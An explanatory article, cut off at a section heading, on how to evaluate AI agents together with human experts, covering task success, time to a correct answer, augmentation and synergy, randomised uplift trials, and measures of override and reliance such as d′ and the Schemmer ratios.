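# Evaluating AI agents with human experts: task success, overrides and trust

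## What it means to evaluate an agent with people in the loop

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. A large language model usually chooses the steps, and the software around it runs them. Developers mostly evaluate agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that an agent attempts alone, with automatic or scripted scoring. In a human-in-the-loop evaluation, a person, typically an expert in the task's field, works with the agent. The evaluation measures whether the work is correct, how long it takes, when the expert overrules the agent, and whether the expert's trust matches the agent's reliability.

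### A task from request to result

Suppose an analyst at a retail company uploads its past sales data and asks an agent to clean the data and fit a model that forecasts demand. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a scenario like this to introduce a tool for supervising data science agents. The agent first plans to explore the records, clean them, build features (the model's input variables), fit several models and recommend one. It then writes code, runs it, reads the results and decides on the next step.

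Some features use past data, so they have no value at the start of a series. Average sales over the previous 28 days, for example, are missing for the first 28 days. The agent handles these gaps with one line of code that deletes every row with a missing value. The code runs without crashing, but the scenario has 500 combinations of store and product, each with its own sales history. With daily records and a 28-day window, that line would delete 14,000 rows that might still have helped the model.

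In the scenario, a warning alerts the user to the deletion, and the user tells the agent to keep rows with partial history. The agent finally recommends a model with an R² of 0.9296, a measure of how closely the predictions match observed sales. The user has the figure recomputed, and it is correct. Recomputing would also have confirmed the model's score if the early rows were still missing, because it checks only the arithmetic, not the choice of data. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about finished spreadsheets, where errors that a user could have spotted at the step where they arose are hidden in the total.

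An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of everything it did, from plan to final answer. In Chen and colleagues' system, the log holds the agent's reasoning, its tool calls with their inputs and outputs, its code, any warnings and errors, and intermediate results such as summaries of the dataset. Hardly anyone reads all of that. The trace is the part that the interface shows to the user. This use of the word follows *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), although Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "trace", "trajectory" and "transcript" as synonyms. The difference matters because the analyst can react only to what is on the screen. Chen and colleagues' system offers five levels of detail, from the title of a stage down to the code. An analyst who reads only the titles sees "Feature Engineering" and, unless a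 warning appears, doesn't see that the agent deleted rows.

The analyst can step in at several points of the run:

| Point in the run | What the agent does | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Proposes a sequence of steps | Approve it, edit it or reject it |
| Work in progress | Writes and runs code | Pause the run, correct one step or take over |
| Consequential action | Prepares to delete rows or recode a variable | Approve or refuse |
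| Final answer | Recommends a model and reports its score | Accept it, modify it or reject it |

Few products offer all of these. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, comes close because users can edit the plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and check the final answer. The spreadsheet agent of Sabouri and colleagues stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that later steps depend on. Posit (2026), a maker of statistical software, has added a data-cleaning mode to its assistant that prompts the user for decisions such as how to recode a variable.

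Any user action that interrupts or redirects a run is an intervention. An override is a narrower category, in which the user rejects, corrects or reverses something the agent proposed or did. Taking over the browser to type a password is an intervention but not an override. Some overrides don't appear in the trajectory. In *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals who worked with agents on problems from their own jobs. One architect rebuilt the walls of an agent's floor plan in a separate design program, a correction that the chat log alone would not have shown. The architect kept the zoning but fixed the circulation around the lobby.

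### Expert alone, agent alone, expert with agent

An evaluation can compare three performances on the forecasting task: the analyst working alone with the usual tools, the agent working alone, and the analyst working with the agent. *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, 2026) describes these three for data visualisation, where the agent proposes a chart and the analyst accepts, rejects or modifies it. The collaboration shows augmentation if the analyst does better with the agent than without it, and synergy if the two together also do better than the agent alone.

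*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) measured all three on the same set of programming tasks. Models alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, programmers alone 18.89%, and programmers with a coding agent 31.11%. Because the programmers did better alone than the models, the gain of about 12 percentage points over the programmers' solo score counts as synergy. The models' score reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its test versions and each of the other models solved at most 10%.

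A person and an agent working together can perform differently from either alone because sometimes only the person knows a fact that changes the analysis. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more. The pattern may depend on a few days with very low step counts. If the person takes the watch off at work, those counts reflect missing data rather than inactivity, and no analysis of the file will reveal that.

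A person working with an agent can also do worse than the person would alone. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented case in which an analyst wants to know how many distinct products bought in November were returned. The AI assistant counts returned units instead of distinct products and answers five. The analyst skims the code and accepts the answer. Two colleagues who work through the same table themselves find the correct answer, which is two.

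A benchmark measures the agent alone. Anthropic describes the basic procedure as giving the AI an input and then applying grading logic to its output, with no real users present. For the forecasting task, a script would run the finished model on sales figures that the agent had never seen and score the error. This is a legitimate measurement, and Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) do not propose abandoning it in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They want the field to shift towards testing teams because benchmarks do not measure how well people and AI work together. They cite earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which tuning a system for the highest accuracy on its own could make it less useful to the team, because people found it harder to predict.

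Standard benchmarks also leave out much of what an expert needs from an agent. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited eleven benchmarks of alignment, meaning how well an AI system's behaviour fits what people want from it. None of the benchmarks measured whether the output helps a user check it.

Some tests use a language model to simulate the user. Kulveit and colleagues recommend this for quick screening, but they expect simulated users to show less fatigue, bias and variety than real ones. Li and Nakahara tested their own measures on a simulated analyst and make no claims about people from the results.

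Studies with real participants can have gaps too. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) compared agents with 29 teams in a data science contest and concluded that people working with AI outperform people or AI alone. But every team could use AI, so the contest had no group working without it. The agents also had ten minutes for each challenge, while the contest lasted ten days.

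When the analyst works with the agent, researchers can record three kinds of outcome. Success and time measure whether the forecast is sound and how long it took, but the same good forecast can come from a reliable agent or from an analyst who rescued a bad run. Overrides show where the analyst stepped in, but a run without overrides may mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the analyst was not checking its work. Trust measures how much the analyst is willing to rely on the agent, but even an analyst who judges the agent perfectly may produce a poor forecast if neither of them can do the task.

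### Grading an agent and studying its users

"Human evaluation" can refer to two different activities. In one, experts grade finished trajectories. A senior statistician, for example, might mark each of fifty runs of the forecasting agent as sound or unsound. Anthropic lists expert review and spot checks among its ways of scoring agents, and uses human grades to calibrate language models that do the same job more cheaply. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes using an automated grader on such records to find out why an agent succeeds or fails. All of these methods evaluate the agent, and the statistician judges its work without taking part in it.

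In the other activity, experts do the work with the agent, and researchers score the result. The score therefore depends on the experts' skill, attention and habits and on the interface, as well as on the agent. A better trace could raise the score even if the agent stayed the same.

When experts review an agent's finished runs, the result describes the agent if their verdicts serve as the standard. If researchers instead check those verdicts against known answers, the result describes people using a particular interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, showed participants tasks that an agent had already completed and asked whether its answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers and scored the participants to compare ways of presenting a trace.

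### What a randomised comparison estimates

An analyst who has just built a forecast with an agent cannot build it again without one as if for the first time, so researchers cannot directly observe what the agent changed for that analyst. Instead, they randomly assign participants to work with or without the agent and measure the difference between the groups' average results. With enough participants, random assignment spreads skill, experience and motivation about evenly across both groups, so a difference too large to attribute to chance is evidence that access to the agent caused it. If analysts chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might all pick the agent, and their better forecasts would be weak evidence that the agent helped.

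In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), for example, 60% of participants with the agent succeeded on a task that involved merging policies, compared with 43% of those without it. Access to the agent therefore raised the success rate by an estimated 17 percentage points. Participants with the agent also took about 60% less time to reach a correct answer.

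An estimate of this kind is an average, so some participants may do worse with the agent even if most do better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also advises readers to treat a single study as informative about one configuration of AI system, task, population and setting. A result from novices with last year's agent may not carry over to specialists with this year's. A trial with only these two groups can establish augmentation but not synergy. To test for synergy, researchers must also run the agent alone on the same tasks.

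In AI policy, such a trial is usually called a human uplift study. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) also apply the term to designs that resemble a randomised trial without full randomisation. They call the term a misnomer because access to AI sometimes makes people perform worse.

### Why interest has grown

Agents now finish long tasks, and this changes the expert's job. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes data analysis agents that repeatedly plan, execute and synthesize, and follow several lines of inquiry at once. The analyst oversees this work, launching, pausing, modifying or terminating whole lines of inquiry rather than directing each step. How well people do this job depends on them as much as on the software, so running the agent alone cannot measure it.

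Law and company policy add to the demand for evidence. Paskov and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most advanced models; New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require public reporting on safety evaluations; and the risk thresholds in AI developers' own safety frameworks. These rules call for evaluations in general, without mentioning uplift studies. But Paskov and colleagues observe that existing methods largely compare AI systems with each other and often miss the effects on users. A good part of the interest in uplift studies comes from concern about misuse. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the researchers who ran them. Seven looked in some way at whether a model could help an attacker, and the researchers expected three of the 16 to remain unpublished for proprietary or security reasons.

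## Measuring task success and time to a correct answer

Whether the analyst does better with the agent depends on what counts as a sound forecast. Researchers can compare the forecast with an answer key or the eventual outcome, have experts score it using a rubric, or check whether the person who will use it accepts it. These standards can give different results for the same forecast.

### Standards of success

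An answer key suits tasks with one checkable result. For the forecast, the key can be sales figures not used to build the model. Grading against a key takes little effort and doesn't depend on the grader's taste, but it covers only what the key's author thought to ask. For example, a model might predict next month's sales well but fail on new products because the agent deleted the early rows of every series.

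A rubric covers more of the job. It might award points for handling missing data sensibly, testing the model on later dates and explaining its limits. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using the same rubric for both groups and choosing graders who have no other role in the study. Researchers should also remove identifying details from the work and shuffle it so that graders don't know who had AI, although a grader may still recognise an agent's style.

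Acceptance by the user, such as the manager who orders stock, tests whether the work meets a real need. But people accept wrong work, as the analyst did in Gu and colleagues' example of the returned products. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) therefore proposes counting the defects that reviewers miss as well as the changes they accept.

The outcome the company cares about is whether its shops run out of stock. That takes months to observe, and it also depends on prices, suppliers and the weather. Few studies measure outcomes of this kind. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than outcomes for patients or health systems. A researcher with several standards to choose from could pick whichever favours the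 agent, so under the trial guidelines researchers should choose a single primary outcome before collecting data.

### Agreement between graders and partial credit

If two experts disagree about which forecasts are sound, the success rate depends on who did the marking. Raw agreement exaggerates their consistency, because graders who pass most of the work will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

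κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 80% of the forecasts and agree on 84%. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between pieces of work. The trial guidelines suggest a minimum, such as 0.70.

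Averaging several graders' scores makes them more reliable. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), people rated 120 conversations for how well the user took account of what the AI knew, and a single rater's reliability was only 0.13. By this formula, reaching 0.70 would take 16 raters. Judgements of that kind are unusually hard to make consistently, but a study that relies on one expert's marks should at least report how well a second expert agrees.

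Partial credit is useful when few people complete a task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. Assessors who did not know which group each participant was in checked each task against a success criterion and an easier milestone. For growing cells, success meant three consecutive rounds with more than 85% of the cells alive, and the milestone was one round with more than 70% alive. Only 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the other group completed the core sequence of tasks, too few for the study to detect anything but a large difference between the groups.

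The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of one task. An agent can likewise help more analysts fit a model without helping more of them produce a usable forecast, so evaluations should report partial credit alongside the success rate, not instead of it.

### Augmentation and synergy

Let H be the average score of people working alone, A the agent's score alone, and HA the score of people working with the agent. Then:

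Augmentation = HA − H

Synergy = HA − max(H, A)

Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show how much augmentation and synergy can differ. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. The combination scored 14 percentage points above people alone (augmentation) but 4 points below the AI, the better of the two alone (a synergy of −4). In classifying bird images, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People were the better of the two alone, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points.

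Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) cite these results in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They converted 370 comparisons to Hedges' g. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores and corrects for small samples, so a g of 0.5 means a difference of half a standard deviation.

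| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, people better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In decision tasks participants chose from fixed options, and in creation tasks they produced open-ended content. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks, based on only 34 comparisons, was not significantly different from zero. To explain the last two rows, Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who outperform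 the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

These averages are a poor guide to current agents. About 85% of the comparisons involved decision tasks, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input. Supervising a long agent run is closer to a creation task. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the augmentation figure may be too high, because tests suggested publication bias in its favour. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

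The experiments also gave people little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where the AI explained its advice, synergy was −0.31 without this feedback and 0.30 with it, though the second estimate is uncertain. None of the studies randomised feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference.

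### Skill alone and skill with AI

Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person. They reanalysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396 in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%.

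The statistical model comes from item response theory, which test designers use to separate a person's ability from a question's difficulty. For a given person and question:

Alone: P(correct) = logistic(θ − β)

With AI: P(correct) = logistic(κ − (β + γ))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. θ is a person's ability without AI, κ is their ability with AI, β is a question's difficulty without AI, and γ is the change in difficulty when AI is available. Someone with θ = 0 has a 27% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 1. If κ = 1 and γ = −0.5, the chance with AI rises to 62%. Three answers give little information about one person, so the model pulls each estimate towards the group average, and the paper's conclusions are about the population rather than individuals.

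The average gain over people working alone was 16 percentage points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but the formulas above define a gain over people alone as augmentation. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, which is synergy in the stricter sense.

Participants in this study improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which copying its answers would not explain. A comparison of averages cannot show whether people copied. The researchers then applied their approach to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw fixed AI advice and could not discuss it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. On average, people with the advice still beat both people alone and the AI alone, but only because the AI was usually right. In a statistical model that treated the questions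 as a sample from a wider set, that advantage held for two tasks but not for a third, on logical reasoning.

Averages also don't show who gains from AI. The correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was only 0.34, so the best solo performers were not always the best with AI. In an agent study, a test of unaided forecasting may therefore be a weak guide to which analysts will supervise the agent well.

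However, synergy does not prove that people can catch an AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that some of the gain came from people answering when they knew and otherwise deferring to the model. Riedl and Weidmann count sensible deference as part of synergy, and also found some gains beyond it. But their questions were short and had fixed answers, and both chatbots date from 2024. It is still unclear how far the results apply to supervising an agent through a long task.

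### Why time to finish misleads

Timing a task only until the analyst says it is finished favors analysts who don't check their work. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), 18 participants each did six analysis tasks with AI tools. An attempt succeeded if the participant resolved all issues within 15 minutes. In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they were done when issues remained. A researcher then pointed out the problem, and the participant had to get the tool to fix it. Only seven attempts ultimately failed.

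Suppose an attempt at a forecast takes 20 minutes with the agent and is right 70% of the time. Without the agent it takes 30 minutes and is right 90% of the time. Dividing time by accuracy gives the time per correct answer:

With the agent: 20 / 0.7 = 28.6 minutes

Without the agent: 30 / 0.9 = 33.3 minutes

Psychologists use nearly the same calculation, the inverse efficiency score, which divides the average time of correct responses by the proportion correct. Vandierendonck (2021) notes in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures* that the score's originators warned against using it when people may be trading accuracy for speed. For example, an analyst who takes half as long and is right half as often gets the same score. In his simulations, trade-offs distorted every combined measure he tested except in one artificial case, where gains and losses cancelled exactly. Evaluators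 should therefore also report time and accuracy separately.

In the analyst's case, dividing time per attempt by success rate also assumes that spotting a wrong forecast takes no time and that each new attempt is equally likely to succeed. If checking takes 15 minutes per attempt, the agent loses its advantage, since (20 + 15) / 0.7 and (30 + 15) / 0.9 both equal 50 minutes.

In practice the analyst would usually repair a wrong forecast rather than start again. If finding and fixing an error takes R minutes, the expected time to a correct forecast is 20 + 0.3R with the agent and 30 + 0.1R without it.

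| Minutes to find and repair an error | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 31 |
| 30 | 29 | 33 |
| 50 | 35 | 35 |
| 90 | 47 | 39 |

The two times are equal when an error takes 50 minutes to fix, and above that, using the agent takes longer. The break-even point is lower if the agent's errors are harder to fix than the analyst's own, which is plausible when the analyst did not write the code. If the analyst's own errors take 30 minutes to fix, the agent saves time only if its errors take less than about 43 minutes.

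This calculation leaves out undetected errors, which result in a bad stock order rather than extra work for the analyst. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest composite measures that include the expected cost of different kinds of error.

### Unfinished work, wrong work and skewed times

Some participants will still be working when the time limit expires. Their times are censored, which means that researchers know only that a correct answer would have taken longer than the limit. Suppose ten analysts have 60 minutes each. Six produce a correct forecast, after 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and four run out of time. The six average 30 minutes, but that figure leaves out the other four. An agent that helps weaker analysts finish can raise the average among finishers, because it now includes their long times.

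A survival curve keeps all ten analysts in the analysis by plotting the share who do not yet have a correct answer. It starts at 100%, reaches 50% at 40 minutes and ends at 40%. Rummel (2017) applied the same idea to usability tests, where some participants never solve a task. The area under the curve is the restricted mean time, which is the average number of minutes, up to the limit, that analysts spend without a correct answer. Here it is 42 minutes, counting the full 60 for each of the four unsuccessful analysts. Hong and colleagues used this measure and found that the group with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. They counted people who dropped out as not completing the task.

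Treating analysts who submit a wrong forecast and leave as censored can overstate the success rate. Standard survival methods assume that censored people had the same chance of later success as those still working, as *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains for medical data. Suppose four of ten analysts submit wrong forecasts after 10 minutes and leave, and the other six submit correct ones after 30 minutes. If the four are censored, a standard survival curve puts the share with a correct forecast by 30 minutes at 100%, when the true share is 60%. The cumulative incidence function avoids this error by counting correct submissions as a share of everyone who started.

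In a better design, researchers return wrong work and keep the clock running until the work is correct or the time is up. Times are then censored only at a fixed limit that is the same for both groups. Telling participants that their work is wrong helps them, though, so both groups must get this feedback on the same terms. The simplest result to report is the share of participants with a correct answer by the limit. The limit needs to be set in advance, because a short one favours the faster group and a long one can hide a real difference in speed.

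Times are also skewed, with many short tasks and a few very long ones. Researchers often compare the logarithms of times, which expresses the result as a ratio. If the agent cuts one task from 10 minutes to 5 but lengthens another from 180 to 190, total time rises by 5 minutes, but averaging on the log scale gives a ratio of about 0.73, a saving of 27%. The ratio describes the effect on a typical task, but an employer paying by the hour cares about the total. Unfinished tasks have no final time, but some survival models can estimate the same kind of ratio with censored times included.

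### Waiting time and several agents at once

The total time to a result shows how soon it arrives but not how much of the expert's time it takes, because the analyst may watch the agent or do other work while it runs. Evaluations should therefore report both user time and machine time. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026), a study of an agent for analysing neutron-scattering data from crystals, measured the time from the first request to the final file and divided it into these two parts. The total fell from 435 minutes for the manual procedure to 86.5 with one model and 94.4 with another.

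Waiting time also depends on the provider's servers, which may be slow on the day of the study. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned each participant a delay and excluded anyone whose typical wait exceeded it by more than 20%.

Developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026) start more agents while they wait, so their task times no longer add up to the time that has passed. Suppose an analyst starts three forecasts at 9:00, 9:05 and 9:10, and each takes 50 minutes to come out right. The task times total 150 minutes, but all three forecasts are ready by 10:00, 60 minutes after the first began. Working alone at 30 minutes per forecast, the analyst would need 90 minutes. The agents therefore look slower than the analyst if task times are added up, but faster if the whole batch is timed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates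 AI systems, considers its own task times unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

Timing the whole batch solves part of the problem but doesn't measure how much attention the work took. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates working time from the messages that people typed to their agents. The method takes little effort, but when one agent starts another, its messages can look like a person's, and people send no messages while they are reading. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* proposes counting switches between tasks, the length of uninterrupted work and the time people need to regain context. It also warns that this kind of monitoring raises privacy concerns and can change how people work.

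## Measuring overrides and calibrated trust

An override helps if the agent was wrong and the user puts it right. It does harm if the agent was right and the user spoils the result. To measure overriding, researchers therefore need to know two things about each output:

| | User accepts | User overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Agent wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

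Suppose two analysts each review 200 forecasts from an agent, of which 160 are right. Each analyst overrides 30. For simplicity, assume every override makes a wrong forecast right or a right one wrong.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts overridden (of 40) | 25 | 5 |
| Right forecasts overridden (of 160) | 5 | 25 |
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 70% |

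The agent alone scores 80%. Analysts A and B override it at the same rate, but A raises the score by ten percentage points and B lowers it by ten, so the override rate alone doesn't show whether overrides help. Interruption rates from product logs have the same problem, because logs rarely record whether the agent was right.

Two rates from the table are more informative. The over-reliance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, is 37.5% for A (15 of 40) and 87.5% for B (35 of 40). The under-reliance rate, the share of right outputs that the user overrides, is 3.1% for A and 15.6% for B. Dividing A's 15 accepted errors by all 200 forecasts would instead give an over-reliance rate of 7.5%, which would fall as the agent made fewer errors even if A caught no larger share of them.

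In practice, an override doesn't always change whether a forecast is wrong. If A spots 25 wrong forecasts but corrects only 15 of them, final accuracy is 85% rather than 90%. Overriding a sound forecast may also produce another sound forecast, which wastes only time. Evaluations should therefore score the output both before and after each override.

### Sensitivity and bias

An analyst who overrides more often will usually catch more errors but also reject more good work. Signal detection theory separates two things that affect how often each happens. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and bias is the general readiness to override.

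Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the user overrides and F the share of right outputs that the user overrides. Then:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. For analyst A, H is 0.625 and F is 0.031, so d′ is 2.18 and c is 0.77. For analyst B, d′ is −0.14 and c is 1.08. An analyst who overrides at random has a d′ of zero, so B does slightly worse than chance. The positive values of c mean that both analysts lean towards accepting.

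Leaning towards accepting can be reasonable, because the best bias depends on how often the agent fails and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose accepting a wrong forecast does nine times as much harm as overriding a right one, and an override always corrects a wrong forecast. The analyst should then override whenever the chance that the forecast is wrong exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

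Some interface changes alter bias but leave sensitivity largely unchanged. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not change how often people followed right advice significantly differently from how often they followed wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. If people accept more advice regardless of whether it is right, the share of appropriate decisions rises whenever the advice is right more often than wrong. Bias can also shift toward rejecting advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that techniques that force people to think before accepting advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

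Sensitivity is hard to estimate when an agent is accurate. An agent that is right 98% of the time makes only about four errors in 200 outputs, too few to measure H precisely. Researchers can plant extra errors, but participants may then become more suspicious than they would be at work.

### The user's own first answer

When an analyst accepts a right forecast, the analyst may have judged it well or may simply have had the same forecast in mind already. To separate these cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. They propose two ratios:

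Relative AI reliance = times the user switches to right advice / times the user's first answer was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = times the user keeps a right first answer / times the user's first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose analyst A had made a forecast alone before seeing each of the agent's 200:

| First answer | Agent | Cases | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
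| Right | Right | 110 | Accepts all |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | Accepts 45, keeps own answer in 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Accepts 5, keeps own answer in 25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Accepts all |

Relative AI reliance is 45/50, or 90%, and relative self-reliance is 25/30, or 83%. The agent misled A in only five of the 15 cases where A accepted a wrong forecast. In the other ten, A's first answer was already wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the advice confirms the first answer, because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, shows that older definitions count cases like those ten as over-reliance. Two papers can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

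Researchers need both ratios because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to take more of the good advice (higher relative AI reliance) than explanations based on the input's features did. But they also made people easier to mislead (lower relative self-reliance) than no explanation did.

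The override rate, the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, d′ and c can be calculated from a verdict on each output and a record of what the user did. The two ratios of Schemmer and colleagues also require the user's own first answer, as does the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses to measure how often people adopt the AI's advice after initially disagreeing with it. If an analyst's first answers always match the agent's, all three are undefined because their denominators are zero.

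Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before seeing the advice, and 20 used novices. Answering first suits short questions, but for a long agent task it means doing the whole job twice, and an analyst who has just spent half an hour on the data is no longer a typical user of the agent. The analyst's result is also hard to compare with the agent's. Their forecasts may differ in a dozen choices about data cleaning, features and testing, several of them defensible, so "agree" and "disagree" no longer have a clear meaning.

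A practical compromise is to ask the analyst for a first answer at only a few decisions, such as how to treat rows with missing history, just before showing the agent's choice. However, asking could draw the analyst's attention to decisions they would otherwise have overlooked. A control group that works without the agent avoids that problem, but it measures only how often people in general make a mistake, not whether this analyst would have made it.

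### Misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

Definitions of reliance based on right and wrong outputs can lead to contradictory recommendations. If people using an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet most of their errors may come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) resolve this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

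They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. Their framework then compares four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever is better on average, the person or the AI.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both recommendations and the case itself, and picks the better bet each time.
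- The constrained benchmark is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- The last score is the one the real person achieves.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the two could add. As shares of that gap:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

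Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Analyst A and the agent disagree in 80 cases, and the agent is right in 50 of them. The baseline is the agent's 80%. If the available information always reveals who is right, the benchmark is 95%, because the only errors left are the ten cases where both are wrong. A follows the agent in 50 of the 80 disagreements, as often as the ideal decision-maker would, so A's reliance loss is zero. But five of those 50 choices are wrong, and A also rejects the agent five times when it is right. The final score is therefore 90%, and the discrimination loss is 5/15, or one third.

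Suppose analyst C starts with the same first answers but follows the agent in 60 of the 80 disagreements, 45 times when it is right and 15 times when it is wrong. C's final accuracy is 85%. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the agent 60 times would reach 90%, so C loses a third of the possible gain by relying on the agent too often and another third by choosing the wrong cases. Advice to trust the agent less could help C but not A, who needs better clues about which forecasts are wrong.

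Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their input, so no interface could have made the human-AI team perform much better than the AI alone.

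The benchmark is harder to calculate than this example suggests. Some errors leave no visible clue, so a benchmark that assumes perfect choices makes people look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. The method requires the person's own recommendation for every case, which again limits its use with long agent runs.

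### Counting overrides in a long run

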